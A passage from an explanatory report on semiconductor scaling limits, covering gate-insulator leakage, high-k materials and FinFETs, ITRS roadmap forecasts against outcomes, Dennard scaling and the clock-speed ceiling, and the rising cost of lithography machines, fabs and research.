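| High-performance | 2007 | 0.6–1.1 nm | 4,000 amperes |
| Low-standby | 2001 | 2.4–2.8 nm | 0.0011 amperes |
| Low-standby | 2007 | 1.2–1.6 nm | 0.0031 amperes |

In 2007 a low-standby-power chip was allowed less than a millionth of the leakage of a high-performance chip, and that limit was why the low-standby-power cells in the roadmap's table were red. For high-performance chips, the obstacles were reliability and making such a thin layer evenly.

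The table gives "equivalent" thicknesses because an insulator other than silicon dioxide can be thicker and still give the gate the same control. Capacitance depends on k divided by d, so a higher k allows a thicker layer. A material with a k of 20 would match 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide at a thickness of 20 / 3.9, or about 5.1 nanometres. The charges inside such a material shift further apart in an electric field, which lets the gate hold more charge at the same voltage. High-k materials usually present a lower energy barrier, so an electron's wave fades less per nanometre, but the extra thickness can more than make up for this. Tunnelling follows from physical law, but the limit on shrinking was a method limit that applied to silicon dioxide.

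Replacing silicon dioxide was still a large risk. Doering said nobody yet knew whether any alternative would be as reliable. The silicon gate also had to change, because a thin layer of it next to the insulator loses its mobile charges and acts as extra insulation, which would cancel much of the new insulator's benefit. A metal gate avoids this. The 2001 edition forecast that chipmakers would need high-k insulators around 2005 and metal gates by about 2007.

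Intel began selling processors with a hafnium-based insulator and metal gates in November 2007. The insulator was electrically equivalent to about 1.0 nanometre of silicon dioxide, within the range in the table. The roadmap was right about the need for these materials and the approximate date, but its forecast was that low-power chips would drive the change. Intel used the new materials first in high-performance processors, and its main rivals took several more years to follow.

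### The fin-shaped transistor

Chipmakers never met the later targets for insulator thickness. The 2001 edition required an equivalent thickness of 0.5 to 0.8 nanometres in 2010 and 0.4 to 0.5 in 2016, but Intel's transistors were still at about 0.9 in 2012. By then Intel had strengthened the gate's control in another way, by changing the shape of the transistor.

In a flat transistor, the gate acts on the channel only from above, so current can still leak from source to drain deeper in the silicon, where the gate has less control. In a fin-shaped transistor, or FinFET, the channel is a thin upright wall, and the gate covers its top and both sides. Every part of the channel is close to the gate, so the transistor switches off more completely without a shorter gate or a thinner insulator.

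According to the 2001 edition, manufacturers might need fins or a similar design by about 2007. Arden thought such designs needed another five to ten years of engineering, which proved more accurate. Intel's first processors with fins went on sale in April 2012.

Arden was too pessimistic about flat transistors, however. He wrote that their gates could not be shorter than 50 nanometres without a severe loss of performance. According to SemiWiki, gates were shorter than the number in a generation's name down to the 32-nanometre generation, Intel's last before it adopted fins. Besides using the new insulators, chipmakers had begun to strain the silicon, stretching or squeezing the crystal so that charges move through it more easily.

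### How the targets for 2016 turned out

The 2001 edition set targets through 2016, ending with a half-pitch of 22 nanometres and a gate length of 9 nanometres. The table compares only some of its main targets with what the industry achieved, so it does not show what share of all the red-cell targets chipmakers met.

| Quantity | Target for 2016 | Value reached | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch, memory | 22 nm | about 21 nm (2017) | Met, about on time |
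| Half-pitch, processors | 22 nm | 18 nm (2020) | About two years late |
| Area of a memory cell | 1,900 nm² | about 2,650 nm² (2017) | Late |
| Transistors on the largest chips | 16.3 billion | 15 billion (2016) | Nearly met |
| Gate length | 9 nm | about 34 nm (2016) | Abandoned |
| Supply voltage, high-performance | 0.4 volts | 0.7 to 0.8 volts (2016) | Not met |
| Wafer diameter | 450 mm | 300 mm (2016) | Abandoned |

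Memory cells missed their size target even though the printing kept up. The 2001 edition assumed that each cell would cover the area of four squares with sides equal to the half-pitch, or about 1,900 square nanometres at a half-pitch of 22 nanometres. Irei's figures for the 2017 roadmap give 2,650 square nanometres, which matches six squares with 21-nanometre sides. Memory makers had reached the planned spacing but not the more compact layout. The 2017 roadmap scheduled a cell of about 1,900 square nanometres for 2019, three years later than planned.

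Processors fell further behind schedule on spacing. Frazzoli (2020), in *Semiconductor industry now "barely in the 18 nm generation" according to IEEE*, reports that the chips sold as "5-nanometre" that year belonged to the 18-nanometre generation by the roadmap's definition. The 2001 schedule halved the half-pitch every six years, so it would have reached 18 nanometres in late 2017.

The gate length missed its target by much more. Phone chips of the "16-nanometre" and "14-nanometre" generations had gates of about 34 nanometres, according to SemiWiki, a length that the 2001 edition had scheduled for 2004 or 2005. Yet the number of transistors per chip came close to its target. *Looking to the Future* reports that a graphics chip Nvidia launched in 2016 had 15 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres. The 2001 edition had forecast 16.3 billion on 572 square millimetres for the largest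 custom chips, so Nvidia's density was about 14 per cent below the target.

Chipmakers could do this because a transistor's area depends on more than its gate. In *IEEE Spectrum*, Samuel K. Moore explains that engineers estimate the smallest possible area by multiplying the distance between neighbouring gates by the distance between neighbouring wires. Both distances can shrink while the gate stays almost the same length, as long as the contacts and insulation still fit between gates. The 9-nanometre gate therefore belonged to the second group of red cells, the values that the industry would never reach. It was meant to make chips denser and faster. Chipmakers got most of the density without it, but clock speeds fell far short of the forecast.

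Larger wafers would have let manufacturers make more chips at once, but the obstacle was at least partly cost. Even the earlier move from 200 to 300 millimetres had been too expensive for any one company to lead, as George Scalise of the Semiconductor Industry Association told the National Academies symposium.

### Names that stopped describing a dimension

The roadmap had to redefine its terms as well as its targets. It originally named each generation after the half-pitch of its memory chips, and down to 500 nanometres the gate length was about equal to it. Gates then became shorter than the name suggested. Press announcements about processor generations caused so much confusion that ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) added the prefix "hp" to numbers that were half-pitches. When fins were later introduced, gates became longer than the name suggested.

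Companies kept using smaller numbers in their product names. Paolo Gargini, who led the ITRS and its successor, proposed in 2020 that they instead give the distance between gates, the distance between wires and the number of layers of transistors.

### Did coordination get the industry past the walls?

Gargini and the others who wrote the roadmap had good reason to think it helped. Frazzoli writes that the ITRS foresaw high-k insulators, metal gates, strained silicon and fins as early as 1998. Irei, drawing on work by Gargini, found that major breakthroughs typically took 12 to 15 years to go from research to mass production. At that pace, companies that began looking for a replacement only after silicon dioxide failed would have been at least a decade late. Suppliers of materials and machines could also see from the shared list of problems what several customers would need, which made it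 safer for them to invest.

The link between planning and research was more direct at SEMATECH. According to Spencer and Seidel, who both worked there, its early workshops identified the need to flatten the insulating layers between a chip's wires. The consortium therefore concentrated on chemical-mechanical polishing, the technique that Burn Lin later blamed himself for not foreseeing. IBM had already developed the method, so SEMATECH's contribution was to help it spread.

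The same workshops also show that a consensus can leave out the solution an industry later adopts. The lithography group considered X-rays for 0.35-micron features but did not foresee that machines using 365-nanometre light could print them. The industry chose 365-nanometre light for these features only in 1994.

In a 1996 study, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared SEMATECH's members with other American chipmakers and estimated that the consortium reduced its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year. They suggested that members were sharing results and duplicating less work. If so, SEMATECH made research more efficient, but its members would also have had a reason to pay for it themselves, which weakens the case for the government's contribution of about $100 million a year. The study measured spending, not technical progress, and appeared before hafnium gates and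 fins reached production, so it cannot show whether coordination got the industry past those walls.

Competition set much of the pace. At the symposium, the economist Dale Jorgenson asked why new generations were arriving every two years when the roadmap had said three. Doering answered that the reason was "purely competitive", and added that the roadmap may have encouraged the race by giving companies a date to beat. The 2001 edition likewise said that firms tried to reach its targets early, which made its tables out of date. Intel's lead with hafnium gates also suggests that knowing about a shared problem was much easier than turning a solution into a product.

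Coordination also had drawbacks. David Mowery, another economist at the symposium, said that equipment makers had relied on the roadmap's timing for 300-millimetre wafers and developed their machines too early. He also warned that a consensus could suppress less orthodox ideas. Spencer and Seidel put the direct cost of the roadmap at only about $1 million a year, but acknowledged that any roadmap is out of date as soon as it is finished.

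Irei concluded that the roadmap's effect on the industry is hard to demonstrate. About a thousand people wrote it, while far more did the research, and there is no comparable chip industry without a roadmap. Most plausibly, the roadmap helped companies and suppliers start work on the right problems early, while competition gave them the reason to finish. The evidence for the role of competition is stronger, because the industry repeatedly departed from the roadmap's schedule when its companies saw an advantage.

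### Why the ITRS ended

The roadmap depended on many companies needing the same information. By its last edition, dated 2015, only a few companies were still developing the most advanced processes. Each had its own secret roadmap and little reason to compare it with its rivals', according to Semiconductor Digest.

That edition also contained a new predicted limit. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reported the forecast that further shrinking would stop being economically worthwhile by 2021, after which manufacturers would stack transistors in layers. The previous edition, only two years earlier, had shown gate lengths continuing to fall. The new limit was essentially economic, and the predicted date was too early for the spacing of gates and wires. TSMC put chips with closer spacing into volume production in late 2022, under the name "3-nanometre".

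The engineering association IEEE took over the work with the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, whose first full edition came out in 2017. It starts from what whole computing systems need and covers far more than shrinking transistors. Its early tables still had a red brick wall. Irei found that the wall for memory cell area was 12 years away in the 2001 edition of the previous roadmap and only four years away in 2017.

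## Processor clock speed: a limit that held

Chipmakers missed the roadmap's targets for clock speed by a wide margin in the same years that they got past the leaking gate insulator. A faster clock makes a processor faster if nothing else changes. *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (Young, 2005) gives typical speeds of 100 megahertz in 1991, 2 gigahertz in 2001 and 3.8 gigahertz in 2005 (a gigahertz is a billion clock cycles a second). In 2024 Intel's fastest desktop processor could briefly reach 6.2 gigahertz. Heat was the main reason that growth slowed from an average of 35 per cent a year between 1991 and 2001 to under 3 per cent a year after 2005.

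### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and other IBM engineers worked out what happens when every part of a transistor shrinks together. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974), they divided all the lengths and voltages by the same factor, s, and multiplied the concentration of added impurities in the silicon by s. The electric field stays the same because voltage and distance shrink together, so electrons move as fast as before over a shorter distance and the transistor switches s times faster. The group tested the rule with s = 5, shrinking the channel from 5 microns to 1. The small transistors behaved almost exactly like the large ones, but with one-fifth of the voltage and current.

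The rule also keeps heat under control. Each switch uses energy proportional to the capacitance C times the square of the voltage V. If n transistors share a unit of area and the clock runs at frequency f, then:

Heat per unit of area ∝ n × C × V² × f

The table follows one chip generation, with s = 1.4, assuming that the same share of transistors switches on each beat.

| Quantity | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays fixed |
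|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | × 2 | × 2 |
| Capacitance of each | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage squared | × 0.5 | × 1 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Heat per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 |

If the voltage is fixed, heat per unit of area rises by a factor of s² each generation, so five generations would multiply it by 32. Heat per unit of area stays constant if the voltage falls, and Dennard and colleagues concluded that the cooling problem would then be "essentially unchanged" however many circuits a chip held. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have run for decades without this scaling, because the added transistors would eventually have melted the chip.

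### Why chips got hotter anyway

Processors heated up even as voltage fell, because designers raised clock speeds faster than Dennard's rule allowed. By Young's figures, features shrank about sixfold between 1991 and 2001, from 0.8 to 0.13 microns, but clock speeds rose 20-fold. The remaining factor of about three came largely from pipelining, which splits each instruction into shorter steps so that a signal passes through fewer gates per clock cycle. This extra speed alone would triple the heat per unit of area. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) puts the physical limit for air cooling at about 130 watts per processor.

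The gains from pipelining were also running out. The roadmap's experts measured a clock cycle in units of the time a simple gate takes to switch. A cycle lasted about 32 units in the 180-nanometre generation and about 25 in the next, and the experts thought a usable clock signal could not go below 6 to 8. They assumed a constant 12 from the 90-nanometre generation on, so any further increase in clock speed would have to come from faster transistors.

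### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold. Below the threshold, an energy barrier keeps most electrons in the source from entering the channel. Heat gives the electrons a range of energies, so a few always have enough to cross. Their number falls exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by kT (Boltzmann's constant times temperature). The time a magnetic grain keeps its direction also depends exponentially on an energy barrier divided by kT.

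Lowering the gate voltage by some amount raises the barrier by at most that amount, multiplied by the electron's charge q. To cut the leakage to a tenth therefore takes at least:

(kT/q) × ln 10 = 25.9 millivolts × 2.30 ≈ 60 millivolts

This is the value at 27 °C. Temperature is the only quantity in it that engineers can change, and a working chip is warmer than 27 °C. At 85 °C the minimum is 71 millivolts. Real transistors need even more, because part of the gate voltage is lost in the silicon underneath.

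The next table gives the leakage of an ideal transistor at 27 °C with its gate at zero volts.

| Threshold | Leakage, as a share of the current at threshold |
|---|---|
| 400 millivolts | 1 in 4.6 million |
| 300 millivolts | 1 in 100,000 |
| 200 millivolts | 1 in 2,150 |
| 100 millivolts | 1 in 46 |

Lowering the threshold voltage by 100 millivolts multiplies the leakage by 10^(100/60), or about 46. A 100-watt chip that lost 1 watt to leakage before the change would lose roughly 46 watts afterwards, even when idle.

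Engineers could instead lower the supply voltage and keep the threshold voltage the same, but that makes the transistor slow. In the formula that Dennard and colleagues used, the current depends on the square of the difference between the supply and threshold voltages. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, cutting the supply from 1 volt to 0.7 reduces the difference from 0.7 to 0.4 volts and the current to a third. The transistor then takes about twice as long to switch, which more than cancels the speed gained by making it smaller. Current falls less steeply in modern transistors, but they also slow down.

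### An exception named in 1974

Dennard and colleagues had pointed out this problem in the paper that introduced the rule. They wrote that leakage below the threshold was an area where the transistor's behaviour "fail[s] to scale", and considered dividing the absolute temperature by s as well. In their example, the chip would have had to run at about 60 kelvin, or −213 °C. They rejected the idea, partly because electrons move more easily in cold silicon, which would upset the rest of the scaling. They were concerned with memory chips, which lose data when charge leaks away, and did not predict when leakage would matter for processors. Typical commercial transistors then had a threshold of about 2 volts, so engineers could lower it many times before the leakage became noticeable.

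In 1995 Dennard and two IBM colleagues, Bijan Davari and Ghavam Shahidi, explained the problem at length in guidelines for transistor design up to 2004, and concluded that it would stay manageable until then. Clock speeds levelled off almost exactly at the end of that period.

The industry still had reason to hope for a way out, because it had escaped a power problem before. Early chips used circuits that drew power all the time. In the mid-1980s most processor designers moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws almost no power except while switching. This cut the power for a given computation more than 30-fold, according to the National Research Council. But Jan Rabaey's textbook *Digital Integrated Circuits* warned in both its 1995 and 2003 editions that this time "there does not seem to be a new technology around the corner".

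### The roadmap's clock-speed forecasts

The industry's roadmap, ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, kept projecting rapid growth. The table gives forecasts from its 2001, 2005 and 2007 editions for the fastest clock on a chip, in gigahertz.

| Edition | For 2007 | For 2010 | For 2016 | For 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 6.7 | 11.5 | 28.8 | – |
| 2005 | 9.3 | 15.1 | 39.7 | 73.1 |
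| 2007 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 12.4 |

The roadmap's 2005 edition raised the forecasts just as actual clock speeds were stalling. It forecast 5.2 gigahertz for 2005, over a third more than Young's figure for that year. In July 2005, Robert Doering, a member of the roadmap committee, said the proposed edition was "significantly more aggressive than previous versions" on several measures, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005).

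The 2007 edition cut the forecast growth in clock speed from about 17 per cent a year to 8. It cited the recent slowdown and the need to keep a chip within about 200 watts, the most its experts thought affordable. It still forecast that transistors themselves would get 17 per cent faster each year, so designers would have to leave much of that speed unused. Even the reduced forecast was far too high. It put clock speed at 6.3 gigahertz in 2011, which Intel's 2024 processor did not quite reach.

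The roadmap's 2005 edition had already raised the 2016 voltage target for high-performance chips from 0.4 volts to 0.8, and the 2007 edition kept that target. The 2005 edition thus dropped most of the expected fall in voltage but still projected faster clocks.

Those two forecasts are hard to reconcile. The 2005 edition predicted that between 2007 and 2020 clock speed would increase by a factor of 7.9, voltage would fall from 1.1 to 0.7 volts and the half-pitch of processors would shrink from 68 to 14 nanometres. According to the heat formula, these changes would multiply heat per unit of area by about 15. The same edition allowed it to rise by only 5 per cent, from 0.61 to 0.64 watts per square millimetre. Both forecasts could be right only if designers kept a rapidly growing share of the transistors idle. The 2007 edition reduced the mismatch, but the same calculation for 2007 to 2022 still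 gives a more than sixfold increase in heat per unit of area.

The roadmap's numbers were targets as well as forecasts, which may explain why its experts were slow to lower them. A researcher who compared the editions later asked people in the industry whether they had failed to foresee the problem or had kept ambitious targets until they were forced to give them up. Dennard replied that he could not judge how much was wishful thinking, but said, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." A company that prepared for faster chips that never came would waste some research money, but one that stopped too early could lose its market. Optimistic targets are therefore reasonable for a company, but poor evidence of what experts thought likely.

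### Paying for speed with power

Chipmakers can still raise the clock speed by raising the voltage, but this greatly increases power. If a clock 20 per cent faster needs 20 per cent more voltage, power rises by 73 per cent (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). Designers also have to allow for differences between transistors, because the slowest gates limit a chip's speed and the leakiest ones determine much of the power it wastes. Slides by Naffziger (2006) show chips with a 25 per cent spread in maximum speed and a more than threefold spread in leakage. If leakage changes tenfold for every 60 millivolts of threshold voltage, a difference of only about 30 millivolts is enough to triple it.

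Chipmakers instead put several processors, or cores, on each chip and ran them at moderate speeds. Two cores at 80 per cent of the speed and voltage use about as much power as one at full speed and can do 1.6 times the work, if programmers can divide the work between them.

### Attempts to get below 60 millivolts

Replacing silicon with another material does not lower the bound if the new transistor still works by raising a barrier against hot electrons. The National Research Council noted that many of the proposed replacements for today's transistors work this way and would face power limits of their own. Fins reduce only the voltage lost in the silicon, so they bring a transistor closer to 60 millivolts but not below it. Engineers can get below 60 millivolts only by changing how the transistor switches, how the gate acts on the barrier, or the temperature.

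*Computing beyond Moore's Law* lists tunnelling transistors among the candidate devices. In these transistors, electrons pass through a thin barrier instead of over it. They can do so only when occupied energy levels on one side line up with empty levels on the other, and the gate controls that alignment. When the levels do not line up, even the most energetic electrons cannot cross, so the 60-millivolt bound does not apply. Researchers have measured values below 60 millivolts in such devices, but usually only at very small currents. Few electrons get through the barrier even when the transistor is on, and defects in the crystal create stray energy levels that let some through when it is off.

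The small current makes the transistor too slow for a fast processor. At 40 millivolts per factor of ten, a transistor needs 200 millivolts instead of 300 to cut its current by a factor of 100,000, so the supply voltage could fall by a tenth of a volt. But if the transistor also carries a tenth of the current, it takes roughly ten times as long to charge the next gate. It might suit a sensor that has to run for years on a small battery.

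Negative-capacitance transistors, which Sayeef Salahuddin and Supriyo Datta proposed in 2008, leave the barrier alone and amplify the gate's effect on it. For an ordinary transistor, the voltage needed to cut the leakage to a tenth is:

60 millivolts × (1 + C_silicon / C_insulator)

The fraction represents the voltage lost in the silicon. Salahuddin and Datta suggested adding a ferroelectric layer, a material whose internal charges line up by themselves, to the insulator. Under the right conditions, such a layer can act as if it had negative capacitance. If C_insulator is −3 times C_silicon, the result is 40 millivolts. The barrier still has to rise by 60 millivolts' worth of energy, but a smaller change in gate voltage raises it.

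However, C_silicon is much larger when the transistor is on than when it is off. In this simple model, the device is stable only if the negative capacitance is larger in magnitude than C_silicon. A layer that meets this condition in the on state has almost no effect in the off state, where leakage matters. If the layer is instead matched to the off state, it becomes unstable as the transistor turns on, and the transistor then switches on and off at different voltages.

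Cooling works in principle, because the bound is proportional to absolute temperature. In liquid nitrogen, at 77 kelvin, the bound falls to about 15 millivolts. If engineers could reduce every voltage in the same proportion, a 100-watt chip would need less than 7 watts at the same clock speed. But a refrigerator has to pump that heat back up to room temperature, which by the laws of thermodynamics takes at least 2.9 watts for each watt removed. The total would be about 26 watts with a perfect refrigerator, and about 64 watts with one that needs three times the minimum power. The refrigerator would also add to the price, and no phone or laptop could carry one.

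Differences between transistors would also matter more at 77 kelvin. A 30-millivolt difference in threshold voltage that triples the leakage at room temperature would multiply it by about 100. If such differences don't shrink with the voltage, engineers could not reduce the voltages by the full amount.

Hobbyists have briefly run desktop processors at more than 9 gigahertz by cooling them with liquid helium. Cost therefore partly limits ordinary clock speeds, because buyers will pay to remove only so much heat. Physical law sets the 60-millivolt bound for any transistor that holds back electrons with a barrier at room temperature, and this bound has kept chipmakers from lowering the voltage enough to make faster clocks affordable.

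## What each way past a limit cost

Buyers have paid for many ways past a limit, though they will not pay to refrigerate an ordinary processor. A High-NA EUV machine costs close to $380 million, according to Cutress. Moore recalled that a piece of equipment cost $12,000 in 1968, so the price has grown by almost 20 per cent a year for 58 years, or about 15 per cent after inflation. That rate is only approximate for lithography machines, because Moore's figure covers production equipment in general.

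### The price of a machine and the price of a feature

Around 1980 a scanning aligner with mirrors cost about $240,000 and a stepper $600,000, according to Chip History's *Lithography tool and competitive transition history*. Castellano's *The lithography equipment marketplace* (2001) reports that Nikon sold 270 lithography machines in 1999 for $1.4 billion, or about $5 million each. By 2015 the best scanners, which used immersion, cost $50 million to $60 million. EUV machines then passed $100 million. Cutress puts the price of a High-NA machine at two to three times that of an ordinary EUV machine, which implies that an ordinary one now costs $130 million to $190 million.

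Newer machines also print finer patterns, on larger wafers and more of them an hour. To account for this, we can divide a machine's price by the number of squares it can print an hour, where each square's sides equal the machine's finest half-pitch. The 1980 stepper printed 11 wafers an hour, each 100 millimetres across, for a total area of about 86,000 square millimetres. At a half-pitch of 1.25 microns, that is 55 billion squares an hour, so the stepper's price works out to about $11,000 for each billion squares of hourly capacity.

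| Machine | Price | Wafers an hour | Finest half-pitch | Price per billion squares an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror aligner, about 1980 | $240,000 | 40 (100 mm) | 1.6 microns | $2,000 |
| Stepper, about 1980 | $600,000 | 11 (100 mm) | 1.25 microns | $11,000 |
| Immersion scanner, 2015 | $55 million | 200 (300 mm) | 36 nm | $5 |
| EUV, 2018 | over $100 million | 125 (300 mm) | 13 nm | over $1.90 |
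| High-NA EUV, 2026 | $380 million | 135 (300 mm) | 8 nm | $2.50 |

The price of a machine rose about 90-fold from the stepper to the immersion scanner, while American consumer prices nearly tripled. But the scanner printed 164 times as much area an hour and fitted 1,200 times as many squares into the same area, so the price per square fell more than 2,000-fold, or about 20 per cent a year. Since 2015 it has fallen by only about 6 per cent a year, and High-NA costs roughly as much per square as the first EUV machines used in production. The calculation leaves out masks, resists, electricity and the repeated exposures that chipmakers use to print features smaller than a single exposure allows.

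It also leaves out defects, which decided the choice between the aligner and the stepper. The aligner was five times cheaper per square, but its wafers had around four defects per square inch, against one for a well-run stepper. Chip History estimates that the stepper could make a working 64-kilobit memory chip for about a fifth of the aligner's cost. Chipmakers took several years to find this out. Their first attempt to mass-produce the 64-kilobit chip failed in 1978, and chip density did not start growing again until 1982.

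The aligner had won its market in the same way. Chip History's *Perkin Elmer* reports that older machines yielded 10 to 20 per cent working chips, often fewer, while the new aligner reputedly yielded around 70 per cent. If a wafer costs $100 to process and holds 100 chips, raising the yield from 15 to 70 per cent cuts the cost of a working chip from $6.67 to $1.43, so a chipmaker can afford a much more expensive machine. Electron beams offered no such saving. A machine that wrote directly on wafers cost $2.3 million and processed three an hour at best, or about $770,000 for each wafer of hourly output, compared with $55,000 for the stepper.

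The industry also paid for research into methods it never used. Castellano put worldwide research spending in 1999 at $538 million for lithography machines, $143 million for masks and $116 million for resists. Five methods were competing to replace optical lithography, and Castellano expected each to need about $500 million. Of the five, only EUV was later used to mass-produce chips.

### Factories and the companies that can afford them

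The cost of a chip factory doubled every four years and reached $14 billion in 2015, according to Irei. This trend is called Rock's law, after Arthur Rock, an early Intel investor. Doubling every four years means growth of 19 per cent a year, close to the long-run growth in machine prices. Exposure machines make up about a fifth of a factory's cost, by Castellano's rule of thumb.

More recent factories have probably cost less than Rock's law predicts. TSMC expected to spend about $20 billion on the factory for its 3-nanometre chips, which went into volume production in late 2022. At the old rate, a factory would have cost about $47 billion by then. The comparison is loose because factories differ in size.

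At the start of the century more than twenty companies could make the most advanced processors of the day, but now only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can. Many of the others still design chips but pay foundries, companies that manufacture for others, to make them. A foundry can fill an expensive factory with orders from many customers. This model was already disrupting the industry in 2001, when George Scalise of the Semiconductor Industry Association described it to the National Academies symposium. Chipmakers traditionally invested about 23 per cent of their revenue in manufacturing to support growth of 17 per cent a year. The foundries were investing about 100 per cent of theirs, and Scalise complained that the extra capacity was driving prices down further than traditional firms could afford.

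Each chip design needs its own set of masks, so sharing a factory does not spread their cost. A set that costs $10 million adds $1 to the cost of each chip if the company sells 10 million of them, but $1,000 if it sells 10,000. Robert Doering predicted at the symposium that chips made in small numbers would eventually cost more in a new generation than in the old one.

Fewer companies now make lithography machines, too. In 1999 Nikon led the market, ahead of ASML, Canon and Silicon Valley Group. ASML later bought Silicon Valley Group and is now the only company that makes EUV machines.

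### The research behind each doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated how much research it takes to keep Moore's law going. Their model is:

Growth rate of chip density = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats chip density as growing at a steady 35 per cent a year, which doubles it about every two years. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so that a pay rise doesn't count as extra research. By this measure, the number of researchers needed to double chip density grew by about 7 per cent a year, and after four decades it was more than 18 times what it had been in the early 1970s. Since density grew at the same rate throughout, research productivity must have fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier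 level.

The blog Nintil questions which companies belong in the calculation. The sample includes Broadcom and Analog Devices, which did not lead in increasing chip density, but leaves out Nvidia. Intel accounts for far more of the spending than any other company. Its research budget grew 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while that of its rival AMD grew only 2.4-fold, so perhaps Intel had become less efficient.

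To test this, Nintil counted only TSMC and the makers of production equipment, which excludes Intel and most spending on chip design. This group's research spending rose 15.6-fold between 1995 and 2015, while wages rose 1.9-fold, so the estimated number of researchers rose about eightfold. That is 11 per cent a year, faster than the average Bloom and colleagues found for the longer period. Nintil concluded that no plausible choice of companies would make research productivity constant. The exact figure is uncertain because the wages are American, while TSMC and several of the suppliers are not. Rivals also duplicate some of each other's research, and when Bloom and colleagues allowed for this, their result weakened but did not disappear.

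Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to using percentage growth as the baseline. After 25 doublings, chips are about 33 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds about 33 million times as much density as the first did. If it takes 18 times as many researchers, each adds nearly two million times as much density as a researcher did in the early 1970s.

Both calculations are correct, but the percentage version is more useful for judging whether the industry can afford to continue. Chipmakers plan and sell in generations, and each generation has needed a larger research budget than the last. This is not necessarily a problem, because sales may grow too. Nintil similarly argues that rising research spending across a whole economy would become worrying only if it took up a large share of output.

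### Does a transistor still get cheaper?

The cost of a transistor is the cost of a piece of processed silicon divided by the number of transistors on it. If a new generation doubles the density and raises the cost of the silicon by 30 per cent, each transistor costs 35 per cent less. If density rises by only 30 per cent, each transistor costs the same as before.

Planners once expected transistors to become much cheaper every year. Irei reproduces targets from the 1994 roadmap in which the cost of a transistor in a mass-produced processor would fall 23 per cent a year, from a thousandth of a cent in 1995 to a fiftieth of that in 2010. In 2001 Doering presented a projection that the cost would fall 18 per cent a year until 2014.

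Those who think costs are still falling can point to the average price of a transistor, which was still declining in 2018. This price is the industry's revenue divided by the number of transistors it makes. They also argue that an expensive EUV machine can lower the total cost of a chip, because it replaces many cheaper steps, shortens production and improves yields, and because chipmakers use it only for the layers that need it.

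But memory chips contain most of the world's transistors, so the average is weak evidence about advanced processors. The price per printed square has fallen slowly since 2015, which also supports imec's view that smaller chips are no longer reliably cheaper.

For leading-edge processors, the old savings of around 20 per cent a year have probably ended, but it is unclear whether a smaller saving remains. Hsiao (2026), in *ASML's rumored move to raise lithography prices sets up rare clash*, reports that the prices of chip manufacturing, memory and packaging all rose this year. These increases do not settle the question, because demand for AI chips lets suppliers charge more even if their own costs have not changed, and chipmakers do not publish their costs.

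### High-NA and the dispute over prices

Cutress cites an analysis, based on work at IBM, in which one High-NA exposure costs about two and a half times as much as an ordinary EUV exposure, making it cheaper than three ordinary exposures but more expensive than two. High-NA reduces the half-pitch from 13 to 8 nanometres, which fits 2.6 times as many squares into the same area, so the cost per square hardly changes. According to the analysis, High-NA should become worthwhile for most layers around 2030, when TSMC also plans to start using it in volume production.

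杨 reports in *报道：ASML计划上调光刻机价格，台积电表示反对* that TSMC has called High-NA EUV machines, at more than €350 million each, too expensive for mass production. In *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker*, Huang (2026) also thinks adoption now depends more on whether chipmakers can justify the cost than on the optics.

Intel has a reason to pay for High-NA EUV machines early. Cutress recalls that it was slow to adopt ordinary EUV and lost years to its rivals. By using High-NA on chips that do not need it, Intel can learn to run the machines before it depends on them. In late 2025, SK Hynix became the first memory maker to install one. Both companies are paying partly to avoid falling behind.

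ASML's prices became a public issue in July 2026. 信報財經新聞's *ASML丨遭台積電反對 艾斯摩爾晶片設備據報仍擬加價* relays a report by The Information, based on four unnamed sources, that ASML had discussed higher EUV prices with TSMC. ASML also planned to charge 10 per cent more for its older deep-ultraviolet machines, and TSMC, its largest customer, was resisting. *ASML's planned Low-NA EUV machine price hikes reportedly frustrate TSMC* (Shilov, 2026) estimates that the increases could cost TSMC billions of dollars. TSMC is particularly exposed because it has chosen to keep using ordinary EUV.

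ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, did not confirm the report but said the rising output of ordinary EUV machines left considerable room for higher prices. If a new machine prints 30 per cent more wafers an hour and ASML charges 30 per cent more for it, TSMC's machine cost per wafer stays the same. Dassen added that any price increase would take time to show up in revenue because customers order machines far in advance.

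TSMC can buy EUV machines only from ASML, and demand is strong. ASML expects sales of €43 billion to €45 billion in 2026. Hsiao (2026) reports in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* that the company plans to raise output of its most important machines by about 30 per cent in each of the next two years. That would increase supply by almost 70 per cent, which may limit further price rises.

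### Who pays for denser disks

The hard disk industry has become similarly concentrated. Only Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba still make drives in large numbers. According to a commentary published with Seagate's March announcement, most drives now go to the largest data-centre operators, who judge them mainly by cost per terabyte. Those customers pay for HAMR. Data centres provided 81 per cent of Seagate's revenue in the last quarter of its 2026 financial year, according to *Seagate HAMRing customers* (Mellor, 2026).

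Higher density has not recently made storage cheaper for data centres. Seagate's data-centre revenue in that quarter was 57 per cent higher than a year earlier, but the capacity it shipped to data centres rose by only 43 per cent, so its revenue per terabyte rose by about 10 per cent. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 37.4 to 52.3 per cent. As with ASML, strong demand and few competitors let Seagate keep much of the benefit.

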